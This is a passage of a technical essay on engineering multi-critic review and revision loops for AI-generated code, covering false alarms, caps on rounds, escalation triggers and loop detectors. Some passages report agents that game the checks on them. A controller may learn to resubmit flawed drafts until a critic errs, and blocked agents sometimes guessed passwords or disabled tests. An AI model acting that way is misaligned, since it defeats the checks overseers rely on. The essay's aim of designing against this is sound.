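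Another way to merge findings is to compare the edits they lead to. *CriticGEC* (2026), a system that corrects Chinese grammar, collects several critiques of a sentence and has the generator revise the sentence separately for each. It then keeps only the individual edits that appear in more than half of the revisions. Critiques can therefore differ in wording and still support the same edit. For example, "strip the email address" and "ignore the email address" might well produce identical code.

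Taking a majority vote on each edit works best when the edits don't depend on each other. Suppose a repair needs two matching changes. One revision makes both, another makes the first but pairs it with a different second change, and a third makes neither. Only the first change has a majority, so the merged draft contains half the repair. For code, it would be safer to vote on complete repairs.

Merging can expose a conflict before it becomes a cycle. If the critics discuss a 46-line function, the demands for at most 40 lines and at least 50 appear side by side in the review. But critics can't reliably predict from a discussion what an edit will break. In the shop's first example, they could all have agreed to fix the injection vulnerability, and the generator could still have chosen the letters-only check that rejected the name O'Brien. The critics therefore also have to judge the new draft.

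### Votes on findings

The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses votes to check findings and vetoes to block changes. In the process that Wang describes, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and verifier agents vote on whether each finding is real. The system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate review covers security. A failed test or an open finding from either review blocks the change. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, but changes to some parts of the code always need at least one person's approval.

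The verifiers' vote can remove a false finding, but it can't overrule a real one just because most reviewers don't care about it. This avoids the worst feature of majority voting on drafts, where the correctness and style critics could choose draft C despite its security hole. For this to work, all the verifiers have to answer the same question. If specialists voted on each other's findings without examining the evidence, they would reject most of the security critic's findings because nobody else had been looking for them.

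Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%. The votes and blocks may have contributed, but the team also tests each change before review and releases it gradually, so these figures don't measure the effect of the votes alone. The review service that Anthropic sells to others does not block changes by default.

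Votes add less information than their number suggests if the verifiers make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent voters with the same error rates would have managed about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap.

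These sentences are often ambiguous even to people, and verifiers that can run code have better evidence to go on. But the nine models came from different companies, and copies of one model probably have even more errors in common. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which every reviewer is Claude. In the blogger's own records, a model from another company did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. This evidence is rough, because the 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, twelve of them concerned the same change, and some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review. The records also concern bugs that Claude missed, and a vote could not have recovered those because it can only remove findings already made.

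### A deciding model or a fixed rule

A builder can give the critics' reports to another model and let it decide. In MARS, the deciding model receives three reviews, each with a verdict and a confidence score. Its instructions are to prefer the position with concrete evidence, to treat confidence with caution and not to count votes. A single reviewer that finds a real bug can therefore outweigh two that miss it.

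The results in *Adversarial Review* only modestly support this approach. MARS solved more programming problems than two independent reviewers did, but it also had a third reviewer and a second round, so the improvement may not be due to the deciding model. On agreement with human reviews, MARS scored 0.501 and the two reviewers without a deciding model scored 0.503.

There is better evidence for using a fixed rule to reach the final verdict. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) compared ways of judging whether code met its requirements, using 750 points on which experts had reached a consensus. The complete system judged each item on a checklist, then applied a fixed rule to turn the results into a verdict. When the model gave its verdict directly, agreement with the experts fell to 0.677, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the system's tiered judgment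 instead left agreement at 0.843, so the checklist mattered much more.

A fixed rule is too rigid for some findings. *CAF-Gen* (2026), a system that maps the structure of arguments, separates blocking errors from optional suggestions. Its reviewer accepted 34.6% of results at first and 91.3% after at most five rounds. But the reviewer was sometimes too strict and could reject a plausible interpretation, so the paper suggests adding an arbiter for debatable cases.

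Cloudflare combines the two approaches. Its coordinating model merges and filters the specialists' findings, reading the source code to check uncertain ones. Fixed rules then turn the findings' severity grades into a decision. For example, the rules withdraw approval when several warnings suggest a pattern of risk. Cloudflare uses its most capable models for the coordinator and cheaper ones for most of the specialists, because it considers merging the hardest job.

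This division also makes sense for revision loops. Merging findings requires understanding them, and a fixed rule can't recognise that two differently worded requests need the same repair. Decisions to accept revisions need to be consistent from one round to the next, and language models aren't reliably consistent. If a model made these decisions and preferred C to A, B to C and A to B in successive rounds, the loop would follow the same cycle as it does under the majority vote.

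The fixed rule still depends on the model's judgment. If Cloudflare's coordinator rates a finding critical in one round and a warning in the next, the same rules will block the draft and then let it through. Storing each ruling with its reasons would help, provided the model can change a ruling only when the code changes or someone produces new evidence. A failed test or a confirmed security hole should also block the draft automatically, whatever the models conclude.

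## False alarms and the limit on rounds

A language-model critic sometimes raises a blocking finding against a draft that meets the critic's standard. This *false alarm* sends the draft back to the generator, so the loop can keep running even when nothing is wrong with the draft. Each additional critic makes a false alarm more likely.

### Sound drafts that fail

Suppose each of *k* critics raises a false alarm with probability *a* in every round, independently of the other critics and of earlier rounds. A sound draft passes a round only if no critic objects, which has probability

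*q* = (1 − *a*)^*k*.

The chance that a sound draft is still unapproved after *n* rounds is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| False alarms per critic | Critics | Sound drafts that pass a given round | Average rounds to approval | Unapproved after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 81% | 1.2 | 0.02% |
| 5% | 8 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 4 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8 | 43% | 2.3 | 6% |
| 20% | 4 | 41% | 2.4 | 7% |
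| 20% | 8 | 17% | 6.0 | 40% |

Halving the false-alarm rate helps about as much as halving the number of critics, and the builder keeps whatever the extra critics catch.

Some real loops stop only when no critic has objections left. For example, *Reviewloop*, by ankitvgupta, is a set of instructions for an agent to revise a change until several commercial review bots have no unresolved comments.

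The table assumes that a sound draft stays sound from round to round, but the generator revises it after every false alarm. With eight critics, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, a sound draft is revised needlessly five times on average before it passes. If each revision has a 5% chance of damaging something that no critic checks, about a fifth of approved drafts will contain such damage, compared with about 7% with four critics.

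### How often critics are wrong

Builders rarely know *a*. Published figures usually give the share of findings that were wrong, which is a different quantity. In paddo's records, Claude checked the second model's findings and rated about one in four as wrong. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic introduces agent based code review for Claude Code*. The true share could be higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

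The share of wrong findings also rises from round to round, even if the critic doesn't change. For example, a single critic might review 100 drafts, half with one flaw and half with none. It catches the flaw 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 20% of all drafts. In the first round it makes 45 real findings and 20 false ones, so 31% are wrong. It approves 44 drafts and sends 56 back. If the generator fixes every flaw the critic reported and breaks nothing, only one of those 56 drafts still has a flaw. In the second round the critic makes about 11 false findings and one real one, so more than 90% are wrong.

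A builder who measures a critic's accuracy on first reviews will therefore trust its later findings too much.

Checking each finding before the generator acts on it can greatly reduce the share of sound drafts that go unapproved. If eight critics each have a 20% false-alarm rate, a verifier that removes three quarters of the false alarms lowers that rate to 5%, and the share of sound drafts still unapproved after five rounds falls from 40% to 0.4%.

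But a verifier reduces false alarms only if it rejects some findings. The developer who writes alexop.dev built a review system modelled on Cloudflare's, and the first version of its verification step confirmed all 43 findings it received. He called this "verification theater". In the new version, a stronger model examines each finding separately and tries to refute it. All 43 findings could in principle have been real, so a better test of a verifier is to plant some false findings and count how many it rejects.

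The generator can also check the critics' findings itself. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, `/ship`, that has Claude review a change and then fix only the findings it judges valid. If the user tells Claude to read comments from another company's bot, it checks each comment's claim against the code. This prevents some needless revisions, but a generator that wrote a bug may also dismiss a correct report of it.

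Builders can also adjust how cautious a critic is. At low effort, Claude's review command shows only its most certain findings, and at higher effort it adds less certain ones. A higher setting will probably catch more flaws and raise more false alarms, so it suits a first review better than a later one.

### A flaw that gets through

Extra rounds also give critics more chances to miss a real flaw. Suppose a critic catches a flaw 90% of the time, and the generator keeps returning the draft without fixing it. The chance that the critic misses the flaw at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If no other critic objects in that round, the loop ends and the flawed draft counts as approved.

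The builder could require two clean rounds in a row, which would cut the chance that the flaw gets through in ten rounds from 65% to 8%. But sound drafts would also have to pass two rounds in a row. With four critics, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, 55% of sound drafts would still be unapproved after five rounds, up from 7%.

It is better to keep each finding open until the generator changes the code in question or someone refutes the finding with evidence, even if the critic doesn't report it again in a later round. The unchanged flaw can then get through only if the critic misses it in the first round, so the risk is at most 10% however long the loop runs.

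False alarms also stay open under this rule, so someone has to be able to dismiss them. When Anthropic's commercial reviewer reviews a change again, it closes its comments on problems the author has fixed. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't respond to replies to its comments, so an author can't persuade it to drop a false finding that way. This does little harm by default, because findings don't block anything. A builder who makes them blocking should add a way to overrule them.

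### Errors that occur together

The formula for *q* assumes that critics make mistakes independently. If they tend to raise false alarms on the same drafts, sound drafts pass more often. Eight critics who each had a 20% false-alarm rate and always made the same errors would pass 80% of sound drafts per round instead of 17%.

Critics that share errors are more likely to all miss the same flaw. When three critics each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it in one round in a thousand if their errors are independent, and in one round in ten if their errors are identical. Critics that are nearly copies of each other are therefore easy to satisfy, even with work that still contains flaws.

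The errors of Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, which is between these extremes. At that correlation, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) predicts that four critics would all pass about 60% of sound drafts per round, compared with 41% if their errors were independent. For eight critics, the figures are about 50% and 17%. But Kohli's models were judging sentences, and the 0.391 correlation covers all their errors, not just false alarms. The correlation between false alarms in code review could be quite different.

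Errors can also persist from one round to the next, and this matters more for the limit on rounds. Suppose each of four critics always objects to 10% of sound drafts, perhaps because those drafts use an unusual but safe method. Each critic also objects to other sound drafts at random, often enough to bring its overall false-alarm rate to 20%. In the first round, the same share of sound drafts is approved as before. After five rounds, however, 35% are still unapproved instead of 7%, and 34% are never approved, however many rounds the builder allows, unless someone overrules the critics that object.

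The best recent evidence that models repeat the same errors comes from writing code. When paddo had Claude Opus repeat one programming task four times, it failed the same two tests every time, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four different effort settings, but Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. If models are equally consistent as reviewers, asking the same model again will find few of the bugs it missed.

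A different model might find faults that the first one misses. In 45 of paddo's 51 second reviews, the reviewer found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, although some of these bugs may have been introduced after Claude's own review. In Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 review the same change separately. Such a pair should share fewer blind spots, but if either model can block a draft, the pair will also raise more false alarms. Two critics that each wrongly block 20% of sound drafts will together block 36% per round if their errors are independent, and 20% if their errors are identical.

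### More than fifty rounds in one night

The team that builds Claude Code disclosed that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) and paddo both mention the case. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Random false alarms alone would rarely cause this. Even with eight critics, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, a sound draft would go unapproved for fifty rounds only about one time in 10,000. But AI agents now produce so many changes that even rare runs like this could happen often. Wang reports that more than 30,000 changes a day landed in Anthropic's main codebase in September, and at that volume a one-in-10,000 event would happen about three times a day. Claude Code has a separate codebase, so this doesn't tell us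 how often its team should expect such a run.

A persistent false alarm or a steady supply of real bugs is a more likely cause. In one of paddo's own changes, which concerned refunds, round after round turned up more bugs. Many were real, and paddo suspects that fixes from earlier rounds had introduced some of them.

The reviewer may also have been checking the wrong code. InfoQ reports that the team's reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change under review. Any large codebase contains old bugs, and fixing the new change doesn't remove them. A finding about one of them can be correct and still be a poor reason to block the draft. Anthropic's commercial service labels such bugs "Pre-existing" to distinguish them from bugs the change introduced. On the Claude Code team, any open finding blocks a change, so that distinction could determine whether a loop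 ever ends.

We can't tell from the number of rounds which of these explanations is right. Someone would have to check how many of the findings were real, how many were new and how many concerned the change.

### What to report after the first review

The simplest way to cut late false alarms is Anthropic's rule that critics raise only Important findings after the first review.

Suppose eight critics each have a 20% false-alarm rate, and three quarters of their false alarms are minor. If they stop raising minor findings after the first round, each critic's rate drops to 5%. About 1% of sound drafts are then still unapproved after five rounds, compared with 40% if the critics keep raising minor findings.

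Under this rule, nobody will report the new minor faults that a revision can introduce. The rule also depends on the critic grading its findings accurately. A model told to raise only important problems might start labelling its style preferences as important. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, the team's technical lead therefore writes down beforehand what counts as Important, what counts as a Nit and what the reviewer should skip.

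Anthropic's documentation suggests several other restrictions that would help a loop settle:

- Report at most five minor findings per review and give only a count of the rest, because prose and configuration files "can be polished forever".
- Cite the file and line that support any claim about how the code behaves.
- Leave out anything that automatic checks already enforce, such as formatting.

The builder also has to make sure the reviewer receives these rules. Anthropic's commercial service reads them from a file called `REVIEW.md`, but Osmani notes that the review command on a developer's own machine doesn't. A team that puts its rule for later reviews in `REVIEW.md` could still get a new batch of minor findings every time someone runs that command.

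Restricting later reviews to changed lines would cut false alarms further, but it is riskier. In Contrast Security's run, the first repair broke requests from other parts of the application, which a critic that looked only at the repaired lines could easily have missed.

### What a cap can and cannot do

An *iteration cap*, a fixed maximum number of rounds, ends the loop regardless of the critics' feedback. It limits how much compute the loop uses, but reaching it isn't evidence that the draft is good or bad.

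When a generator alternates between two drafts, an arbitrary cap on rounds can determine which one users get. The shop's generator alternated between a letters-only check and doubled apostrophes, starting with the letters-only check. If the builder ships whatever draft is current when the loop stops, a cap of three produces the letters-only check, and O'Brien can't see his orders. A cap of four produces the doubled apostrophes, so he can see them, but the query relies on home-made protection against attackers.

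False alarms can also make a sound draft reach the cap. Suppose that 5% of a team's tasks have critics whose demands conflict, so that no draft can satisfy them all, and that the other 95% start with a sound draft. The team allows five rounds. With four critics, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, 58% of the drafts that reach the cap have nothing wrong with them. With eight critics at the same rate, 88% do. With four critics at a 5% rate, almost every draft that reaches the cap does so because of a real conflict.

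The caps in use are mostly between three and five rounds:

| System | Limit |
|---|---|
| Aider | 3 attempts to fix reported errors |
| Claude Code team's reviewer | 3 rounds |
| SELF-REFINE | 4 iterations |
| CAF-Gen | 5 rounds |
| `/ship` | 7 days |

Aider is an open-source coding assistant that returns errors from linters, tests and failed edits to the model. It allows three further attempts, called "reflections" in its source code. Reliable programs seldom raise false alarms, so a low cap does Aider little harm. With four model critics that each raise a false alarm on 20% of sound drafts, the same cap would leave 21% of sound drafts unapproved, and with eight it would leave 58%.

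With `/ship`, Claude watches a proposed change for up to seven days, dealing with failed checks and new comments, and stops earlier if someone merges or closes the change. A time limit makes sense when the critics include people who may take days to answer. But it doesn't limit the number of revisions, so fast critics can get through many rounds in seven days.

A spending limit can fail more dangerously. When a company reaches its monthly limit on Anthropic's review service, the service skips the review and posts a comment explaining why. A review that breaks down or takes too long also produces no findings. A loop that treats the absence of findings as approval would accept a draft that nobody had reviewed, so the builder should require proof that every critic finished.

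### Choosing the number

A builder can work out a sensible cap from the false-alarm rate, the speed at which drafts improve, and the cost of a round.

If the builder is willing to leave a share δ of sound drafts unapproved, the number of rounds needed is

*n* = ln δ / ln(1 − *q*), rounded up.

For δ = 5% and a 20% false-alarm rate, four critics need six rounds and eight need 17. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, four need two rounds and eight need three.

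These rounds only get a sound draft approved, and the loop needs more rounds to produce one. In the leaflet whose two critics wanted equal parts and 100 words on risks, the surplus on benefits started at 400 words and halved every round. If both critics tolerate a surplus of ten words, the draft becomes acceptable after six rounds. Getting past false alarms takes six more, so the cap should be about 12. If the critics ask for nearly opposite changes, the draft takes many more rounds to become acceptable, as the cos²θ rate shows.

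The cost of further rounds can justify stopping earlier. A cap is useful because the builder doesn't know whether the loop can succeed, and each failed round makes success less likely. If the builder knew that the draft was sound, every round would have the same chance of success, so it would make sense either to continue until approval or not to start.

Suppose that 95% of loops can succeed, with a chance *q* in each round, and that the other 5% never will. After *n* failed rounds, the probability that a loop is one of those that can succeed is

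*s* = 0.95(1 − *q*)^*n* / (0.95(1 − *q*)^*n* + 0.05).

If handing the case to an engineer costs $100, another round is worth *s* × *q* × $100. Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, so this estimate uses $20 per round. With four critics, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, *q* is 41%. After five failures, *s* is 58% and a sixth round is worth about $24, which is more than it costs. After six failures, *s* is 45% and a seventh round is worth about $18, which is less than it costs, so the cap should be six rounds.

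At $3 a round, the budget in GitHub's test, the same calculation gives a cap of 11 rounds. With eight critics at a 20% rate and $20 a round, the first round is worth $16, less than it costs. A team in that position should improve its critics before setting a cap.

This calculation counts only the benefit of getting a draft approved. Rounds that find real bugs are worth more, so a team should use the calculation to decide when to stop repeating reviews, not whether to review at all.

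### Loops without a working limit

Some agents have no effective limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which an agent can keep calling models or tools and nothing is certain to stop it. Their program reads an agent's source code, traces every path by which a step's output can trigger the same step again, and checks whether a limit covers that path. It reported 74 possible failures across 6,549 agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

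That is 0.7% of the projects, but the true share could be higher. Hou and colleagues checked only the cases their program reported, so the 68 exclude any it missed. They also left out loops that make no progress, because those can't be identified from source code alone. The study would not count a review loop as a failure if it cycled between two drafts until it reached a cap of 1,000 rounds.

In one confirmed case, a program kept calling a model as long as each reply contained a request for another web search. Each call added the latest messages to the history, so the calls also got longer. The code had a break statement, but it ended only an inner loop, so nothing else would stop the outer one.

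A review loop that ends only when every critic approves has the same weakness, because its only exit depends on the models' output. An attacker could keep the loop running at the owner's expense by submitting a document that one critic will always reject.

Popular toolkits for building agents, including LangChain and CrewAI, provide caps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, set them wrongly or put them outside the loop. Many developers don't use these toolkits at all. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding, and found that none ran on a general-purpose toolkit. Their developers have to write their own limits, which needn't be difficult. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven at about 100 lines, limits both steps and cost.

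The limit on cost matters because a cap on rounds doesn't limit the number of attempts or calls within each round. ReLook, for example, allowed up to ten revision attempts per round, so five rounds could mean 50 attempts. Each attempt may also involve several tool calls, with retries when a call fails. The safest arrangement is a single budget for all calls, including the critics'.

### Learning when to stop

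A fixed cap applies the same limit to every loop, but a builder with records of past loops can do better. The simplest method is to find what share of the loops that failed *n* rounds succeeded in the next one. If 40% succeeded in the second round, 15% in the third and 2% in the fourth, the fourth is probably not worth running. This method uses measured success rates instead of guesses about *q* and the share of hopeless loops.

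The builder could also train a controller, a model that reads the state of a loop and decides whether to run another round. The controller could allow more rounds when findings are disappearing than when the same complaint keeps returning.

If every past loop stopped after three rounds, the records contain no evidence about a fourth. To get that evidence, the builder has to let some loops, chosen at random, run past the usual cap.

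A controller that earns a reward whenever the critics approve a draft may learn to keep resubmitting flawed drafts until a critic makes a mistake. A critic that catches an unchanged flaw 90% of the time is more likely than not to miss it at least once in seven more rounds. The reward should therefore depend on something outside the loop, such as tests that neither the generator nor the critics have seen, or whether the team later had to undo the change.

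## When to stop the loop and ask someone

An *escalation trigger* stops a loop when its records contain a particular sign of trouble, and passes the case to a person or a deciding model. A cap on rounds, by contrast, stops every loop after the same number of rounds, whatever is going wrong. Ideally, the trigger fires early when a loop can't succeed and doesn't fire when the loop is a round or two from success.

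### Four triggers

Each of these triggers applies only while a blocking finding remains.

| Trigger | Fires when |
|---|---|
| Repeated draft | The new draft is identical to any earlier one |
| Undone edit | The new draft puts back text that an earlier revision deleted |
| Repeated finding | A finding from the last review appears again in this one |
| Stalled count | This review has at least as many blocking findings as the last one |

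Contrast Security recommends watching for repeated findings and stalled counts, and would hand a run to a person whenever the number of findings fails to fall. In its own failed run, where the number rose from one to seven, this rule would have called in a person after round two.

To find identical drafts, a program computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint of the text, and compares it with the earlier hashes. Renaming a single variable changes the hash, so a builder may also want to catch near matches. For these, it is better to check whether the new draft is closer to some older draft than to the one just before it, as happens when a loop returns to an earlier version. A small edit distance alone isn't enough, because a slowly converging loop also produces drafts that resemble earlier ones.

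To detect cycling, each new draft should be checked against every earlier one. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, 2026) had two models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in short C++ programs, with no record of earlier versions. The models cycled more often, and in longer cycles, when they changed one passage at a time than when they rewrote the whole file. Checking only the previous two drafts would miss the longer cycles. Some of the cycles alternated between correct and incorrect programs, so whoever takes over should get the best draft, which may not be the latest. Both models are small and now old, and stronger ones may cycle less.

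The undone-edit trigger needs a minimum size, such as one whole statement, because revisions often add and remove blank lines and closing brackets. It also doesn't fire when the model deletes a recent addition, since that can be progress. The shop's generator, for example, had to delete its letters-only check to reach the placeholder.

A repeated finding means the same fault in the same place, however the critic words it. Otherwise, a reworded complaint could look like a new one and hide the lack of progress.

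### The triggers on three traces

The shop's drafts cycle between two versions. The odd drafts accept only letters and fail the tests, while the even drafts double the apostrophes, which the security critic blocks.

The leaflet is an example of slow convergence. Its surplus on benefits starts at 400 words and halves each round, so with a tolerance of ten words, the balance critic blocks six drafts in a row and approves the seventh.

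In the drifting loop, the shop's generator answers each round of findings by adding a feature, in which the critics then find new faults. One of these features limits each customer's view to 20 orders. Over five drafts, the critics report 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 blocking findings, with no repeats, and they approve draft 5. No customer in the tests has more than three orders, so nobody notices that a customer with 30 now sees only 20.

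| Trigger | Cycle | Slow convergence | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated draft | Fires at draft 3 | Silent | Silent |
| Undone edit | Fires at draft 3 | Silent | Silent |
| Repeated finding | Never fires | Fires at draft 2, wrongly | Silent |
| Stalled count | Fires at draft 2 | Fires at draft 2, wrongly | Silent |

The repeated-finding trigger misses the cycle because the two critics take turns objecting. A builder can fix this by also counting a finding that returns after an absence, so that the trigger fires at draft 3. It would then also catch cycles in which the fault comes back but the exact text doesn't. But it can fire too early, because some returning faults are fixed in later revisions. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied models repairing the code that configures cloud servers. Of the 2,639 security checks that went from passing to failing, 36.6% later passed again,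 four fifths of them at the next revision. Waiting one extra round would therefore avoid about 29% of the alarms, and waiting longer would avoid only another 7%.

On the slow leaflet, two triggers fire just after the generator has halved the excess length, because they treat "too long by 400 words" and "too long by 200 words" as the same complaint. If the critic gives a number, the builder can count a finding as repeated only when its number hasn't improved. The undone-edit trigger doesn't fire because it compares whole rounds. If the system compared each critic's edit separately, the trigger might fire in the second round, when the generator puts back words about risks that it has just cut.

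Stopping when the count stalls would also have ended the shop's original loop one revision before it succeeded. Its drafts had 3, 1, 1 and 0 blocking findings. Random false alarms cause the same mistake. Suppose eight critics each raise one false finding on 20% of sound drafts, and that out of every 100 loops, 95 start with a sound draft and five have critics in real conflict. At the second review, about 43 sound drafts would go to a person along with the five conflicts. Requiring two stalls in a row cuts the 43 to about 20. Using four critics with a 5% false-alarm rate each helps more, because only three sound drafts would then go to a person after a single stall.

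No trigger fires on the drifting loop, and the stalled-count trigger does not fire because the count looks healthy. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes how such loops start when a security report is vague. The repair tends to spread across files, and later rounds go into undoing side effects or chasing new symptoms. One warning sign is that most new findings concern code the loop has added. This also happens in healthy loops, as when the shop's placeholder made a line too long, so it should prompt a check against the original task rather than an automatic stop. A test with a 30-order customer, written before the first round, would have caught the fault.

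Even a correct alarm may not justify stopping. The shop's generator needed 19 revisions on average to escape its cycle by chance. At $20 a round, escaping costs $380 on average, so it is better to hand the case to an engineer for $100, but at $3 a round the average is only $57 and the loop should continue. But a builder rarely knows the chance of escape, and that chance is zero if the critics' demands conflict.

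### When drafts stop changing

A builder can also stop a loop once its drafts hardly change. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tried this with a small model that answered questions and revised its answers for a critic. A program represented each draft's meaning as a list of numbers, and the loop stopped after two revisions in a row each changed the meaning by less than 0.06. One small change wasn't enough because a larger one could follow it; the changes shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

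On 60 test questions, the stopping rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft used 86% fewer, and those answers scored no worse. So the experiment is better evidence that six rounds were too many than that the rule stops at the right moment.

The text can also change a lot while its meaning changes little. In one run, the answer to a yes-or-no question grew from 110 words to 162, but the measured change in meaning was 0.007.

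### Detectors in current tools

Many coding agents have loop detectors, but these mostly watch tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. OpenDev, an open-source terminal agent, is typical. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains that OpenDev hashes each call's tool name and inputs and keeps the last 20 hashes. If one appears three times, OpenDev warns the model and skips that turn. If the same call comes up again, it pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. Bui added the pause because a model can ignore a warning. The older iteration limits took much longer to catch an agent that, for example, kept trying to read a file that didn't exist.

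Other detectors count differently:

- The system in Fan, Zhang and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the model to change approach after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures.
- OpenHands, another coding agent, compares results as well as actions. Four identical pairs count as stuck, and so do three repeated errors or two steps that alternate six times.
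- OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lets the builder choose what happens at each threshold. One option gives the next turn to a stronger model, then returns to the cheaper one.

These rules don't suit revision loops, because a loop that is working properly runs the same test command every round. OpenDev's detector would count the third test run as a repeat if it came within 20 calls. OpenRouter's would count it too, since using other tools in between doesn't reset the count, although a builder can set it to ignore certain calls. The detector that Fan and colleagues used avoids this mistake because an edit between two test runs ends the streak. For the same reason, it would never detect the shop's generator alternating between two drafts. OpenHands checks for alternation, but most caps on rounds would end the loop before the sixth repeat. Builders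 of revision loops should therefore hash the whole draft at the end of each round, even if the agent already has a detector.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several things to try after an alarm, including giving the model a hint, banning the repeated action, and returning to a point before the loop began. If those fail, it recommends giving the user the partial results and asking for guidance.

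In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (July 2026), Macedo proposed that every loop should have a budget, a detector for lack of progress, and a named end state. The states are success, no-op (nothing needed doing), blocked, stalled and exhausted, and running out of budget never counts as success. This addresses Contrast Security's complaint that a loop that stopped without finishing looks the same as one that finished. The named states also help people decide what to do next. A stalled generator may only need a stronger model for one turn, while a blocked one needs something from outside the loop.

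Macedo examined 50 loop designs in a public catalogue and found that 74% name their end states and 36% include human approval, mostly before destructive or costly actions. These are written designs, so the figures don't measure how well the loops run.

### Generators that don't ask

A generator could also stop and ask for help by itself, but most models are poor at this. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then broke their working environment, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents found enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after about seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

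Giving agents a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the 39 calls to 17.5 and the 34% to 6.7%. It also reduced the share of runs in which agents attempted something unsafe after they had the evidence, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, from 3.9% to 0.7%. A generator facing incompatible critics may similarly weaken a test, so it seems worthwhile to let it hand the conflict to a person instead.

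The tool had a small drawback. In ten runs, the agents gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. One small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detected failure patterns and reminded the model of the evidence. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs that the model handed over from 16.3% to 42.5%, with no detectable effect on ordinary tasks.

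Generators will probably find a deadlock harder to recognise when two critics' demands conflict than when a file is read-only, because the critics make only reasonable requests, while the file produces a plain error message.

### Finding the demands that conflict

If the critics' demands are incompatible, more rounds can't help, and someone has to relax a demand. That person first needs to know which demands conflict. A *minimal conflicting set* is a group of demands that no draft can satisfy together, although a draft could satisfy the rest if any one of them were dropped.

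*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes the standard way to find a minimal set of conflicting demands. The procedure starts with all the demands and removes them one at a time, putting a demand back only if the remaining ones can all be met without it.

Suppose six critics make these demands of a leaflet:

1. At most 200 words in total
2. At least 80 words on benefits
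3. At least 100 words on risks
4. At least 50 words on dosage
5. No more words on benefits than on risks
6. No sentence longer than 20 words

| Demand removed | Shortest leaflet that meets the others | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | 230 words, now allowed | Put it back |
| 2 (benefits) | 150 words | Put it back |
| 3 (risks) | 210 words, over the limit | Leave it out |
| 4 (dosage) | 160 words | Put it back |
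| 5 (balance) | 130 words | Put it back |
| 6 (sentences) | 210 words, over the limit | Leave it out |

By the fourth row, demand 3 is gone. The remaining demands (1, 2, 4 and 5) together need 210 words, but the limit is 200.

One pass is enough because adding demands can never end a conflict. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) requires only this assumption. If the other demands can be met together once demand 2 is dropped, then so can any smaller group of them, so demand 2 stays essential as the list shrinks.

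A list of demands can contain more than one conflict. Here demands 1, 2, 3 and 4 also conflict, because they need 230 words, more than the total allows. If the owner of the leaflet sees only the first conflict and drops the balance rule, the loop will get stuck again. *Improving MUC extraction thanks to local search* (2013) describes how to avoid this by finding a conflict, relaxing it, and repeating until the remaining demands can all be met. Relaxing a demand that belongs to both conflicts saves time. Raising the total to 230 words would resolve both, as would lowering the minimum for benefits to 50 words or for dosage to 20.

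The method finds a set of demands that are all needed to produce a conflict, though another conflict may involve fewer demands. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) explains this difference and describes a version that removes demands in groups. A builder could put all of one critic's demands in a group and always keep the task's own requirements. Grouping reduces the number of tests, and keeping the requirements prevents the search from resolving the conflict by abandoning the task.

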